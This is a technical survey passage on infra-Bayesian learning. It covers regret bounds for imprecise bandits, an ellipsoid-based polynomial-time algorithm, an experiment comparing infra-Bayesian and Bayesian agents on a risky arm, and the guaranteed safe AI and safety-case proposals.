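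$$R_T = TV^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t, y_t)\right], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)].$$

The benchmark $V^*$ is the reward per round that someone who knew $h^*$ could guarantee. It is easier to match than the best arm in hindsight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one arm yields a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm guarantees the higher reward, 0.4. If the probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, a learner who sticks to the second arm has no regret relative to $V^*$, but gets 0.3 less per round than it would from the first arm.

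In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of these problems. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended such bounds to a wider setting that includes small reinforcement learning problems. Neither paper showed how to achieve these bounds with a reasonable amount of computation.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it considers possible. It first tries any arm for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome, then plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over these outcomes. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is at first optimistic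 about what the opponent can do, and the learner enlarges it whenever an observed average falls outside.

The simplest version plays each arm for a block of $n$ rounds. A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add regret of order $n$, but there are only about $\log n$ of these. Every other block adds about $\sqrt{n}$, because the average of $n$ outcomes has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over $T/n$ blocks, total regret is of order $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms. Setting $n = T^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 over a million rounds before constants. GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000. The improved algorithm wastes fewer rounds because it ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly conflict with the ellipsoid. No learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

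Small changes make the problem intractable. It becomes NP-hard if the set of outcomes is a simplex (all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, or if the set of arms is a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when $h^*$ is known. In another case, learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems in which actions don't affect later rounds. In their most informative test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm occasionally loses 1,000, so its average reward per pull is 9.6 lower than the other arm's. In safe worlds, it is 0.4 higher. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and guards against both possibilities.

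| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disastrous results of a bad prior, but in safe worlds its regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. The test also favours it by using a very bad prior. Ignoring what an agent learns along the way, the risky arm is a good bet only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%, since $0.04 \times 9.6 = 0.96 \times 0.4$. A Bayesian who thought that 10% of worlds were risky would also be cautious, but Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%. They acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

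*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though the theory may still bring researchers closer to good ones. The polynomial-time algorithm has a strong guarantee, but only for a narrow class of problems. Critics also object to an extension of the framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism because its agents must act as if no event had negative value, which conflicts with the common view that it is bad to create people who suffer.

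### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to require guarantees for entire AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, AI developers should have to show that their systems meet safety standards at least as strict as the high ones already required of critical infrastructure.

The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The result might be an upper limit on the probability of harm. They think research could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive with others.

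The world model raises the same difficulty as an ambiguity set, because the proof covers only what the model includes. A verified controller might keep a power grid's voltage within limits in every modelled state and still fail after an engineer rewires a substation. Using a set of world models would cover more possibilities. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple's July 2026 introduction to imprecise beliefs for examples where ordinary probabilities are not enough. Their project received funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

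A power grid has measurable voltages and agreed limits, but the harm a general assistant can do depends on how millions of people react to its answers. Nobody can yet write a world model that covers those reactions, or the matching specification. A safety case requires less. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can combine test results and monitoring with a proof about one component, such as the software that limits which files an agent may change. Work on safety cases, such as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), also cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.
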